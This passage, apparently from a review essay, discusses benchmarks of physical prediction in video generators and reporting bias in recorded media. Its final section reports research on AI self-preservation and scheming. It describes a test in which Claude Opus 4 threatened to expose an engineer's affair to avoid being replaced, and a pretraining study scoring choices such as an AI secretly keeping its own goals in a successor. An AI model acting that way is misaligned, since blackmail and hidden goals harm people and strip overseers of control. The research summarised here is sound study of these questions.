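| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The two columns use different formulas, so a model's change in rank is more informative than its change in score. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and was the only model that did worse with the new descriptions.

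Sora 2's results show that a score can depend heavily on things other than physics. Better instructions alone doubled its score on the original test, from 12.7 to 25.3, partly by reducing unwanted camera movement. In October 2025, soon after its release, it had scored 42.8 in a single run with the original instructions, but by April 2026 the service was producing much worse results under the same name.

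### Which kinds of event go wrong

A single score also doesn't show which kinds of event a model gets wrong. *WorldBench* (2026) tests physical concepts separately by measuring how well the objects in a generated video overlap with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Over 33 frames, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-1 with 7 billion weights scored 0.73 on scenes with columns, 0.37 on a bouncing ball and 0.20 on two balls. Over 121 frames, the scores fell to 0.56, 0.16 and 0.14. The bouncing-ball score fell by more than half, as one would expect if small errors build up from one bounce to the next. But an object that barely moves will overlap with its true position whatever the model has learned about physics, so part of the difference between categories may come from how much the objects move.

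*PhyGround* uses human raters instead. Its 459 annotators scored 2,000 generated videos separately on 13 physical laws. Each annotator rated about 13 videos, whereas three people rated more than 500 each for an earlier benchmark, so fatigue should be less of a problem.

In *Apple-π* (2026), models generally did worse on events that involve several physical laws than on events that involve one. For example, when a ball rolls off a table, its speed at the edge determines where it lands. A model that handles rolling and falling correctly on their own can still fail if it doesn't carry that speed from the roll into the fall.

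### Two frames with opposite futures

All these tests score one video at a time, so they can miss whether a model's predictions depend on the details of the scene. Suppose a model always shows cups near the edge of a table falling off. Each video may look plausible, and many will be right, even though the cup's exact position has no effect on what the model shows.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, designed a benchmark, FlipTest, to detect this. Its basic unit is a pair of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it falls. In general, the outcome is

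$$y(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(s) > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the state of the scene, $y$ is 1 if the event happens, and $m$ is the distance past the tipping point, or its equivalent in another task. For a ball resting on a pipe, for instance, $m$ is the difference between the radius of the pipe's opening and that of the ball.

Half of the 300 pairs come from ten simulated tasks and half from fifteen real-world tasks. For each picture in a pair, the generator receives the picture and a description that mentions both possible outcomes, and makes one video. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then classify which outcome the video shows, regardless of how realistic the motion is. The generator passes a pair only if both models identify the correct outcome in both videos.

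A generator that chose outcomes at random would be right half the time on each picture, so it would pass a quarter of the pairs. One that always showed the cube falling would also be right on half the pictures, but would pass none of the pairs, because it would get one picture in each pair wrong.

| Model | Simulated pairs | Real pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 5.3% | 31.3% | 18.3% |
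| MiniMax-H3 | 3.3% | 25.3% | 14.3% |
| Wan2.2 | 3.3% | 24.7% | 14.0% |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 5.3% | 22.7% | 14.0% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 5.3% | 22.0% | 13.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 5.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 3.3% | 17.3% | 10.3% |
| VPP2 | 1.3% | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| LingBot-Video | 2.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 2.0% | 9.3% | 5.7% |

The averages are below 25% mainly because the models kept showing the same outcome for both pictures in a pair. Among pairs with clear videos, they did this for 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of real ones. So a score below chance doesn't mean a model would be wrong about a single picture more often than a coin toss.

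The published counts also differ between real and simulated scenes. On real pairs, the eleven models together passed 307 and got at most 55 the wrong way round, so when they distinguished between two real pictures, they were usually right. On simulated pairs they passed 60 and reversed 42, which is little better than chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain familiar cues, such as a ring obviously wider than the post it must fit over. The simulated pictures in a pair differ only in the quantity that decides the outcome. This may also explain why generators did better on real scenes in FlipTest but worse on them in *Apple-π*.

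### Controls and sweeps

A model might also pass some pairs because its output changes with any small change in the picture. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made groups of four simulated pictures with equal steps between them, at $-3\delta$, $-\delta$, $+\delta$ and $+3\delta$ from the tipping point. Only the middle step crosses it. They then calculated

$$SS = \text{CFR} - \text{SFR}$$

where CFR is how often the predicted outcome changes on the middle step and SFR is how often it changes on the outer two. A model that ignores the picture scores zero, and so does one that changes its answer at random. All eleven generators scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none of them differed reliably from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in words from the same pictures, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, for a score of +0.46.

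In the strictest test, Luo and colleagues gave three generators four simulated tasks with four scenes each, placing an object at 30 positions on both sides of the tipping point. The generators showed the event, such as a cube falling, almost equally often on both sides, with a difference of at most six percentage points. A generator with a rough idea of the boundary would show the cube falling more often as it moved outwards. The rates stayed flat even at the positions furthest from the tipping point, where the outcome is easiest to see, so the failures weren't limited to positions close to it.

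Larger models did only slightly better. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super averaged 13.7%, compared with 10.7% for the smaller Cosmos3-Nano and 10.3% for the older Cosmos-Predict2.5. NVIDIA builds all three for robots and other physical systems, but the general-purpose Wan2.2 scored 14.0%. The two generators designed for robotics, VPP2 and LingBot-Video, scored 8.0% and 6.3%. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on reasoning tasks, also scored 14.0%. This last comparison is the most controlled, since the other models differ in many ways besides size or type of training.

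### Where the answer gets lost

To predict an outcome on video, a model has to identify the state of the scene from the picture, infer what happens next, and draw it. Luo and colleagues investigated which of these steps fails.

They first told the generators what would happen, for example by changing "the box either stays put or tips over" to "the box tips over". Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other model improved too. The higher figure relied on one judge instead of two, but this explains little of the gain, because using that judge alone would have raised the model's original score on real pairs by only about three points. The best generator could therefore produce most of the correct outcomes when told what they were. It still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, and scored lower on simulated pairs (60.7%) than on real ones (86.7%).

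They then tested systems that don't have to draw anything. Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, passed 87.3% of the real pairs when it answered in words and 93.3% when it worked as an agent, writing and running code to measure the picture. On the frames with 30 positions per scene, its accuracy rose from 74.2% without code to over 99% with it. Without code, its errors were concentrated near the tipping point, where it tended to predict a fall or slide too early.

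The picture therefore contained the information that decided the outcome, and a program could usually extract it. The physics was easier than the measuring. When the team also gave the agent a physics simulator, running the simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. Measuring was slow, at about ten minutes per picture. The agent also passed only 60% of the pairs in which a hand removes the support from a leaning stack of books. The important distances in those pictures are three-dimensional and hard to measure from one view.

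These comparisons don't show exactly where a generator loses the information. The network might fail to detect a cube's overhang, or detect it and not use it. It might not use the overhang because training captions, such as those for Cosmos 3, often state the outcome. A generator trained on such captions may have trouble with a description that mentions two outcomes without specifying which occurs.

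### Limits of FlipTest

Each generator made only one video per picture, and another attempt might have shown a different outcome. The result for any one pair is therefore unreliable, but this can't explain the low averages. A generator that showed the right outcome 70% of the time for every picture would pass about 49% of the pairs.

The judges are a bigger concern. Both are Gemini models, as are the highest-scoring generator and the vision-language model and agents that did so much better. A bias towards Gemini could affect the ranking of the generators, but it wouldn't explain why all of them scored so low. Ordinary labelling mistakes matter more, since Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the team's hand labels on only 79% of 600 videos, and any wrong label can make a generator fail a pair. The vision-language model and agents answered in text, so they didn't need a judge. This difference may explain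 some of the gap between 31.3% and 87.3%, but the gap is too large for it to be the main reason. The control test is less vulnerable to these problems because it compares a generator with itself.

Only 59 of the 300 "real" pictures come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic images, whose correct outcomes follow from how the team made them rather than from a recorded event. FlipTest also mostly covers rigid objects with a sharp tipping point and gives the models a single still picture, so a generator that gets these cases wrong might still predict an event correctly once it is under way.

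### Lamps in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, studied continuous motion and got a much more favourable result. They used six existing video generators, including Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, to predict how a lamp hanging from a ceiling swings during an earthquake. Each model received a first frame and a record of the ceiling's movement.

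Without further training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The team then trained them on 5,206 simulated clips, using the usual flow-matching loss. The loss contained no physics, but every clip followed the equation

$$\ddot\theta = -\omega_n^2\sin\theta - 2\zeta\omega_n\dot\theta - \frac{\ddot u\cos\theta}{L_d}$$

where $\theta$ is the lamp's angle, $u$ is the position of the ceiling, $\omega_n$ sets the natural speed of the swing, $\zeta$ is the damping, and $L_d$ is a length that depends on how the lamp's weight is distributed. One dot means a rate of change, and two dots mean an acceleration.

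Li and colleagues tested for three features of the motion, each harder to learn than the last:

- The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's own natural frequency. All six models reproduced this.
- The lamp should rise at both ends of its swing, because a rigid rod keeps it on a circle. Five models reproduced this, while SANA-Video 2.0 departed too far from the circle.
- Wide swings should take longer than narrow ones. Five models reproduced this after seeing two seconds of real motion, and SANA-Video 2.0 did so only at one of the two angles tested.

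The third feature is the nonlinear one. For a widest angle of $\theta_0$, the time for one full swing is

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

where $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing. The swing takes 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for just 0.74% of the squared movement in the training clips, and most of it came from the 1% of clip segments with swings beyond 45 degrees. The models had therefore seen a few wide swings, but getting them slightly wrong would have added very little to the loss.

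The team also checked whether the models had copied the timing from the two seconds of motion. They replaced those seconds with a false swing that took the same time at every width, and the models' wide swings still took longer than their narrow ones. The models could also handle lamps outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the timing of Wan2.2's swings implied lengths within 6.3% of the true ones. Copying the nearest training lamp would have produced an error of at least 14%.

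This is the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found, and pretraining may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same clips. These fitted the familiar motion better than Wan2.2 did and learned the slowing of wide swings. But when they started from one picture of a lamp at a wide angle, they couldn't preserve its shape, and they merged three lamps into one. The pretrained generators kept all three lamps. Earlier training on ordinary video had apparently taught them something about objects that carried over to the new task, though not how a lamp swings.

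Given only a single picture of a lamp held at a wide angle, Wan2.2 was the only model that reproduced the slowing, and it did so in three of four sets of runs. HunyuanVideo-1.5 left the lamp frozen at 60 degrees every time, although it swung the lamp properly when given two seconds of motion. It could continue a motion but couldn't start one from a still picture, as FlipTest requires.

Brief events were another weakness. In an extension with a block that rocks on the floor, Wan2.2 learned the rocking but reproduced only 31% of the sudden loss of speed when the block hits the ground. Errors also accumulated, because each model generated two seconds of video at a time and based each part on the one before. Giving the six models the correct previous two seconds instead of their own removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error in the lamp's position.

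### How an event looks and what decides it

Luo and colleagues conclude that today's video models have learned "how the future *looks*, but not what *decides* it". Their evidence is strong for simulated scenes that start from a still picture, because the outcome in the generated videos hardly depended on the quantity that determines it. The conclusion is too sweeping for the real scenes, where models that distinguished a pair at all usually got its outcomes the right way round.

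The results don't rule out that predicting video can teach a model what decides an event. Li and colleagues used the ordinary loss, and their models learned how a lamp's length and the width of its swing affect its motion. But their clips all showed swinging lamps, so the way a lamp swung noticeably affected the loss. In web video, a cup's exact position on a table seldom affects the loss much. Luo and colleagues suggest training on pairs like theirs, so that a model has to distinguish similar pictures with different futures. If that worked on new kinds of task, the failure would be due more to the choice of clips than to prediction itself.

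FlipTest also doesn't support the view that understanding requires a body, because Gemini 4 Argon, which has no body, did far better than the generators. LeCun's supporters can cite the result as evidence against generating pixels, but all eleven video models were generators, so it doesn't show that a model such as V-JEPA 2 would have done better.

A robot that uses one of these generators to predict whether a cup will stay on a shelf may get the same answer wherever it puts the cup. Luo and colleagues propose having an agent measure the scene, a simulator calculate the outcome where necessary, and the video model only draw it.

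## How far recorded media differ from the world they show

A video generator learns from its training clips how often cups fall, but people chose which clips to film, upload and keep. They seldom choose clips in which a cup stays where someone put it. The generator can therefore fit its footage very well and still be badly wrong about how often things happen.

### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the gap between reality and its description in text. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People wrote "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

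They also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the text also covers crashes in other years and countries, but that cannot explain such a large difference between motorcycles and planes.

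Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias. People leave out what their audience already expects, so they say when a pencil is blue but rarely when it is yellow. They also prefer to write about what interests people. Hardly anyone writes down very basic knowledge, such as that people can't walk through walls. Video has an advantage here because a camera filming a person in a corridor also records the walls, whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

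The same idea applies to recordings of any kind. The share of an event $e$ in a dataset is

$$q(e) = \frac{p(e)\,r(e)}{\sum_{e'} p(e')\,r(e')}$$

where $p(e)$ is how often the event happens and $r(e)$ is the probability that someone records it and keeps the recording. The sum runs over all kinds of event, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that 1 cup in 1,000 falls, and that people are 500 times as likely to film and keep a fall as an uneventful cup. For every 1,000 cups, the fall counts for 1 × 500 = 500 and the others for 999 × 1 = 999. Falls therefore make up 500 out of 1,499, or about a third of the clips.

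Collecting ten times as much footage in the same way would leave the share at a third, so the network's estimate would become more precise but remain wrong.

This kind of selection distorts how often cups fall on screen much more than how they fall, because gravity acts the same way whether or not anyone is filming. The exception is when people choose clips by their outcome. If half of all dropped cups break, and people are four times as likely to post the ones that do, then 80% of the dropped cups in the clips will break. A network trained on them would overestimate how fragile cups are.

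### Staging, editing and framing

Film-makers also change the events themselves. An actor's coffee cup may be empty, so it moves too easily, and the bottle that breaks over someone's head may be made of a brittle resin that shatters at a light blow. Special effects can make an object follow a path that no real object would. All of this counts as correct under the training loss, because the target is whatever appears in the recording.

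Editing changes time. A cut can take a kettle from cold to boiling in an instant, and slow motion or time-lapse alters the apparent strength of gravity. A dropped cup falls a distance $h = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$. If the video plays at $k$ times normal speed, the same fall takes $t/k$ on screen, so the cup appears to accelerate at

$$g' = k^2 g$$

At 40% of normal speed, $k^2$ is 0.16, so objects appear to fall with about the same acceleration as on the Moon. A network can learn the correct acceleration from such clips only if something else in the picture indicates the playback speed.

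Generated videos often have odd timing. In *PhyWorldBench*, a test of video generators, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report slow-motion effects in videos from Luma and Open-Sora-Plan. They also describe an apple that floated in the air, then dropped when the camera moved. They think the generators produce cinematic effects at the expense of physical accuracy. Slow-motion footage in the training data could be a cause, but they did not trace the effect to particular clips.

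Editors often add sound after filming, so the clink of a cup in a scene may come from a different cup in a studio. NVIDIA removed much of the music and off-screen speech from its training clips, but this filtering could easily miss a well-timed sound effect, which is neither. A network trained on such clips would learn the sound audiences expect a cup to make.

Framing can hide the cause of an event. In a close-up of a cup sliding off a table, the elbow that pushed it may be outside the picture. Training the network on more clips helps only if some of them show the cause.

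### Resuscitation on television

It is usually hard to measure how far recorded media depart from reality, because comparable real-world figures rarely exist. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is an exception, since doctors publish survival rates. Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, watched 97 episodes of three American programmes and recorded what happened to the 60 patients who received CPR.

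| Programme | Patients | Survived the cardiac arrest | Known to have left hospital alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER* | 31 | 68% | Programme rarely follows patients that far |
| *Chicago Hope* | 11 | 64% | 36% |
| *Rescue 911* | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Highest rate in the medical literature | | 40% | 30% |

Across the three programmes, 77% of patients survived the arrest. The study's figure for long-term survival, 67%, is less reliable because it counts as survivors 18 *ER* patients whose outcomes the programme never showed. Without them, the figure is 37%, still above the highest published rate.

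*Rescue 911* had the highest survival rate, although it was the only one of the three to re-enact real rescues. Its producers chose rescues that had succeeded, so the show would give a false impression of the odds of survival even if every story were accurate.

The programmes also misrepresented who needs CPR. Children, teenagers and young adults made up 65% of the patients, and only 28% of the arrests had a cardiac cause, compared with 75% to 95% in reality. Diem and colleagues acknowledge that these differences complicate the comparison of survival rates. But youth and injury can't easily explain the gap in survival, since published survival rates after arrests caused by injury are also no higher than 30%.

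Later programmes also misrepresent CPR. Lantos (2022), in *CPR still better on TV*, notes that outcomes in *House* and *Grey's Anatomy* were better than in real life, and that European programmes show worse outcomes than American ones. The University of Pittsburgh's *What TV Gets Wrong About CPR* (2026) describes a study of 169 American episodes in which bystanders gave CPR. On screen, 80% of the recipients were in public places, whereas 80% of real cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home. Nearly half of the episodes showed mouth-to-mouth breathing, although the American Heart Association had endorsed a simpler method without it in 2008.

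The Pittsburgh researchers found that on-screen CPR did match reality in one respect. Most recipients were white men, and in real life, women and Black and Latino people are less likely to receive CPR from a bystander. Accurate footage can therefore also teach a model an existing inequality.

These studies examined television programmes, not AI models. A language model trained on *ER* subtitles was probably also trained on medical articles that give the real rates, so the rates it gives won't necessarily be as optimistic as those on television.

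### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Image generators seem to repeat some conventions of the pictures they learned from. Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, and generated clocks often show the same time. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested this on 52 image generators in October 2026. Every prompt asked for three clocks, and the prompts differed only in what the clocks should show. The table gives the results for the 20 current models, two of which couldn't accept the drawing.

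| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | (no correct answer) | 69% |
| 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand, in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the three dials | 75% | 2% |

A clock at 10:10 is a reasonable picture when the prompt doesn't give a time, and an error only when the prompt asks for a different one. A model's tendency to draw 10:10 by default is partly separate from its ability to draw a requested time. Without a requested time, Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10, but it got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 set only 6 of 27 clocks to 10:10, but it got none of the nine pictures right.

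In six pictures from an earlier trial, the generator wrote the requested time on the dial as text but left the hands at 10:10. This suggests that some models can reproduce the digits but fail to convert them into angles for the hands.

The proposed cause is the many advertisements in training sets. This is plausible, but Cazzaniga had no access to the training sets and calls it a hypothesis that the study does not test. AI models read the clocks, and the two main models agreed on 96% of them. Nobody has yet checked a random sample of the matching readings by eye, so mistakes that both models made could have gone unnoticed.

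As of October 2026, most current models still fail some of the time, but GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst got every picture right from the digits alone, in 27 attempts each across two platforms.

### Wine glasses and bananas

Wine glasses are a similar case, though the evidence is much weaker. *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, a comment from Liverpool Hope University, says that image generators asked for a full glass used to produce a half-filled one every time. It attributes this to the training pictures, most of which show half-filled glasses. People rarely fill a wine glass to the brim, and photographers have little reason to show one that way.

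Most reports of this failure are single pictures that users have posted. In *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the older generator DALL-E had the problem but its successor seemed not to. *OpenAI's Image 2 Just Killed the King*, a 2026 product comparison on a company blog, describes a GPT Image 2 picture of a glass filled to the top. *Follow Up*, a hobbyist's post, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 left a gap when asked for a full glass of wine, but that request is ambiguous, since a waiter would leave a gap too. At least one current model can fill the glass, but a handful of pictures can't show how reliably it does so.

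Models that learned only from text had trouble with colour. People expect bananas to be yellow, so they have more reason to mention a green one. This makes "green banana" a more common phrase than "yellow banana", according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026). A model that judged typical colours by how often words occur together would get the colour of bananas wrong. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 study of this effect by Paik and colleagues as evidence that models trained on both pictures and text do well on typical colours. A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if the caption doesn't mention it.

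Most leading models now train on images, so they have less reason to make this mistake. But Kamath and colleagues left colour out of their tests because they considered it an easier problem, so their results don't show how 2026 models perform on it.

### What captions leave out

Reporting bias still affects models that learn from pictures and their captions. Someone who posts a group photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. The picture shows all 37 people, but training a model to match it with that caption doesn't help the model learn to count.

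Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for words about number, position, time and negation, then checked samples by hand. In LAION, a web collection of about two billion captioned images, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions really described where things were in relation to each other, while 3.2% contained the word "black". Captions written by language models were more detailed, but seldom mentioned what happened before or after the moment in the picture.

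On tests of these four skills, openly available models scored 54 percentage points below people on average. Larger models and more data did not close the gap by themselves, and neither did adding translated captions from other languages. The team thinks this is because a larger collection still contains captions by people with the same habits.

Changing the instructions given to caption writers worked better. People captioning the same photographs described number and position two to three times as often under instructions from two newer projects as under those from an older one. A model also performed better after further training on captions written to the team's own instructions.

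### Requests for impossible physics

A video generator's training footage rarely shows wine falling upwards. PhyWorldBench uses requests for events like this to test whether generators can depart from their training data. Its 1,050 prompts cover ten categories, including "Anti-Physics", which asks for events that break physical laws. The team generated videos with twelve models from 2024 and early 2025. A video passed if most of three human raters agreed that it showed the right objects and event, as well as every physical effect listed for that prompt. The table gives the pass rates for five of the models.

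| Generator | Basic physics | Several principles combined | Impossible physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 2.0 | 31.2% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Sora Turbo | 24.6% | 18.8% | 3.9% |
| Kling 1.6 | 23.5% | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Luma | 22.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.3 | 9.6% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Kling scored highest on impossible physics, at 4.2%, and three of the twelve models scored zero. The category has only 105 prompts, so Kling's score represents about four videos and the ranking means little. Versions of NVIDIA's older Cosmos model with 7 and 14 billion weights both scored 2.0%, so the larger network didn't help.

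Gu and colleagues say that models often failed by producing a more reasonable scene than the one requested. For example, one prompt asked for a glass of wine in which the wine had reversed gravity, and the result was a still picture of an ordinary glass. The researchers conclude that the models imitate their training data instead of understanding physics.

The result is good evidence that these generators couldn't easily depart from their training data, but weaker evidence about their understanding. A generator that models gravity well might also keep the wine in the glass if its training hadn't taught it to follow such a request. The generators were also poor at ordinary physics, so some of the failures probably didn't happen because the requested events were impossible. Showing that a model represents gravity as something it can change would require a model that usually gets normal falls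 right and can also slow, speed up or reverse them on request.

Imitation of common footage doesn't explain every error that video generators make. In one PhyWorldBench video, a glass fell from a table and remained intact. Imitation would more likely produce too many broken glasses, since breakages are the sort of event that people film and keep. The team also wrote 20 pairs of prompts, each with a version that called for a sudden visual change and a softer version. The models succeeded on 22.1% of the sudden changes and 42.1% of the softer ones. Sudden changes may be harder to generate, however often they occur in the training data.

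Vision-language models show a similar tendency when they judge videos, and often explain away unrealistic events unless the prompt includes a warning that the video was generated. Gu and colleagues measured how well a model's judgments about physics separated good videos from bad, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 75.1 with their full method and 65.6 without the warning. They suggest this is because the models trained mostly on real videos, in which whatever happens is possible.

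### Correcting the footage

Developers could easily rebalance the data if they knew how much more likely people were to film and keep each kind of event. In the example of the cups, they would count each clip of a fall as 1/500 of an ordinary clip during training, so that falls again made up 1 in 1,000 of the weighted total. But nobody knows these probabilities for most events, and weighting cannot restore events that nobody recorded.

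Training data with the true proportions isn't necessarily better for a developer's purposes, either. A robot that has to avoid breaking cups will learn more from clips in which a third of the cups fall than from clips in which hardly any do. The bias is harmful when the robot treats the share of falls in its training clips as the chance that the cup in front of it will fall.

Egocentric footage gets closer to the true proportions, because a head camera keeps recording when nothing interesting happens. But it contains few rare events. If wearers put down ten cups an hour and 1 in 1,000 fell, Ego4D's 3,670 hours would show cups being put down 36,700 times and about 37 falls. That is enough to estimate roughly how often cups fall, but too few to learn much about how different cups break. Online clips are better for that. Egocentric footage is also somewhat selective, because people decide when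 to wear the camera.

Simulated scenes let developers choose the proportions themselves. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) used them to address the clock problem. Four older generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, had placed both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. The team used a computer to draw clocks showing times across the full twelve hours, then had another model turn the drawings into realistic pictures with the hands in the same places. A version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that they trained on these pictures drew between 63% and 78% of its clocks correctly, depending on who or what read them.

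The new pictures were only part of the change. The team also stopped relying on words for the time and gave the model each hand's angle $\theta$ as a pair of numbers,

$$\phi(\theta) = (\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$$

These numbers change smoothly as the hand passes twelve, while the angle itself jumps from 360 degrees to 0. A further stage of training discouraged the model from swapping the hour and minute hands. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much balanced pictures alone would have achieved.

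The same method worked for fractions of round objects, such as three eighths of a pizza. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 89.5%. The model also generalized to kinds of object that were not in the training pictures, with 88.8% accuracy, but the team had to train separate versions for clocks and fractions.

Nobody has shown that more footage or text of the same kind fixes any of these failures. Models got better at typical colours when they were given pictures, which are a different kind of evidence. Some commercial generators now draw the right time or a full glass, but outsiders can't tell whether the cause was more data, better captions or a change in design. Other improvements depended on someone first noticing what was missing. Models got better at counting and spatial description when people wrote down what they usually leave out, and better at clocks when researchers supplied the missing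 times.

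## Whether language models take up the conduct they find in stories

A computer that does its job and shuts down when asked offers a screenwriter little drama, so stories about AI tend to feature machines like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew after learning that they may disconnect it. This is another case of reporting bias, and it reaches language models through the novels, subtitles and plot summaries in their training data. Some researchers suspect that models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way.

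### How a scene can call up a character

In a story, the next word depends on who is speaking. A butler and a burglar say different things when someone finds them in the library at night. To predict that word well, a language model has to infer what kind of character is speaking from clues such as the character's job, the tone and the genre.

Developers later train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, but its weights still contain much of what it learned about other characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a version of this account called the persona selection model, according to which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them.

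A simple formula expresses the idea:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_c P(c \mid s)\,P(a \mid c, s)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, $a$ is an action, and the sum runs over the kinds of character $c$ that might be in the scene. Suppose a loyal AI would blackmail someone to prevent its own replacement 1% of the time, and a scheming AI would do so 80% of the time. If the scene suggests a 10% chance that the AI is a schemer, the model's probability of blackmail is about 9%. If the scene reads like a thriller and the chance rises to 60%, the probability is about 48%. Training on polite conversations might make a schemer very unlikely in a chat but reduce its probability much less in a thriller.

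The best-known case is a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Fortune (2025) describes how Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company with access to its email. The messages revealed that another AI system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a version in which the company is called Summit Bridge and the man with the secret is an executive named Kyle Johnson. A viewer familiar with thrillers could guess that the affair is there to be used for blackmail.

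### Training with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects a model's conduct. They compared language models with 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text from which software had removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters such as HAL negatively, about 9% of the text. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, while the other's showed AIs that considered behaving badly and chose not to. These documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries.

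The team then gave each model questions that described a short scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The team called choices like the second one misaligned, meaning that they go against what the developers intend. The first set of 2,671 questions covered the same scenarios as the synthetic documents, and the second set of 1,503 had no matching documents.

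The table shows how often the models made the misaligned choice. The last column gives the rate after the models had also trained on conversations and human-style preferences, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | First set | Second set | First set, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
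| Bad examples added only in the last tenth of pretraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had the clearest effect. The result on the first set of questions would be weak evidence alone, because the training text included about 2,800 good documents for each question. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the second set, and most of the benefit remained after later training. The two sets are still very similar, because the same AI model wrote both from texts about AI safety.

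The effect of filtering is harder to interpret. A model that chose at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is closer to no preference than to a preference for bad conduct. Because the team presented the options in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one position, so some of the drop from 45% to 31% may come from answers that depended less on the order of the options.

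### Bad examples with good results

Models don't seem to simply copy the AIs in their training text. When Tice and colleagues added examples of AIs behaving badly throughout pretraining, the misaligned rate rose by six points on the first set of questions but didn't change on the second, where simple copying should also have raised it. After later training, this model had a lower misaligned rate than the unfiltered one on the first set, at 21% against 34%, and also did better on the second. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may give a model a clearer representation of it, which later training can suppress more easily.

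That explanation also has to account for the fourth row of the table, where a model received bad examples only near the end of pretraining. It got about a tenth as many, yet it became much worse on both sets and stayed worse than the unfiltered model after later training. Timing seems to matter a great deal, and nobody has explained why. Each condition also had only one training run, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

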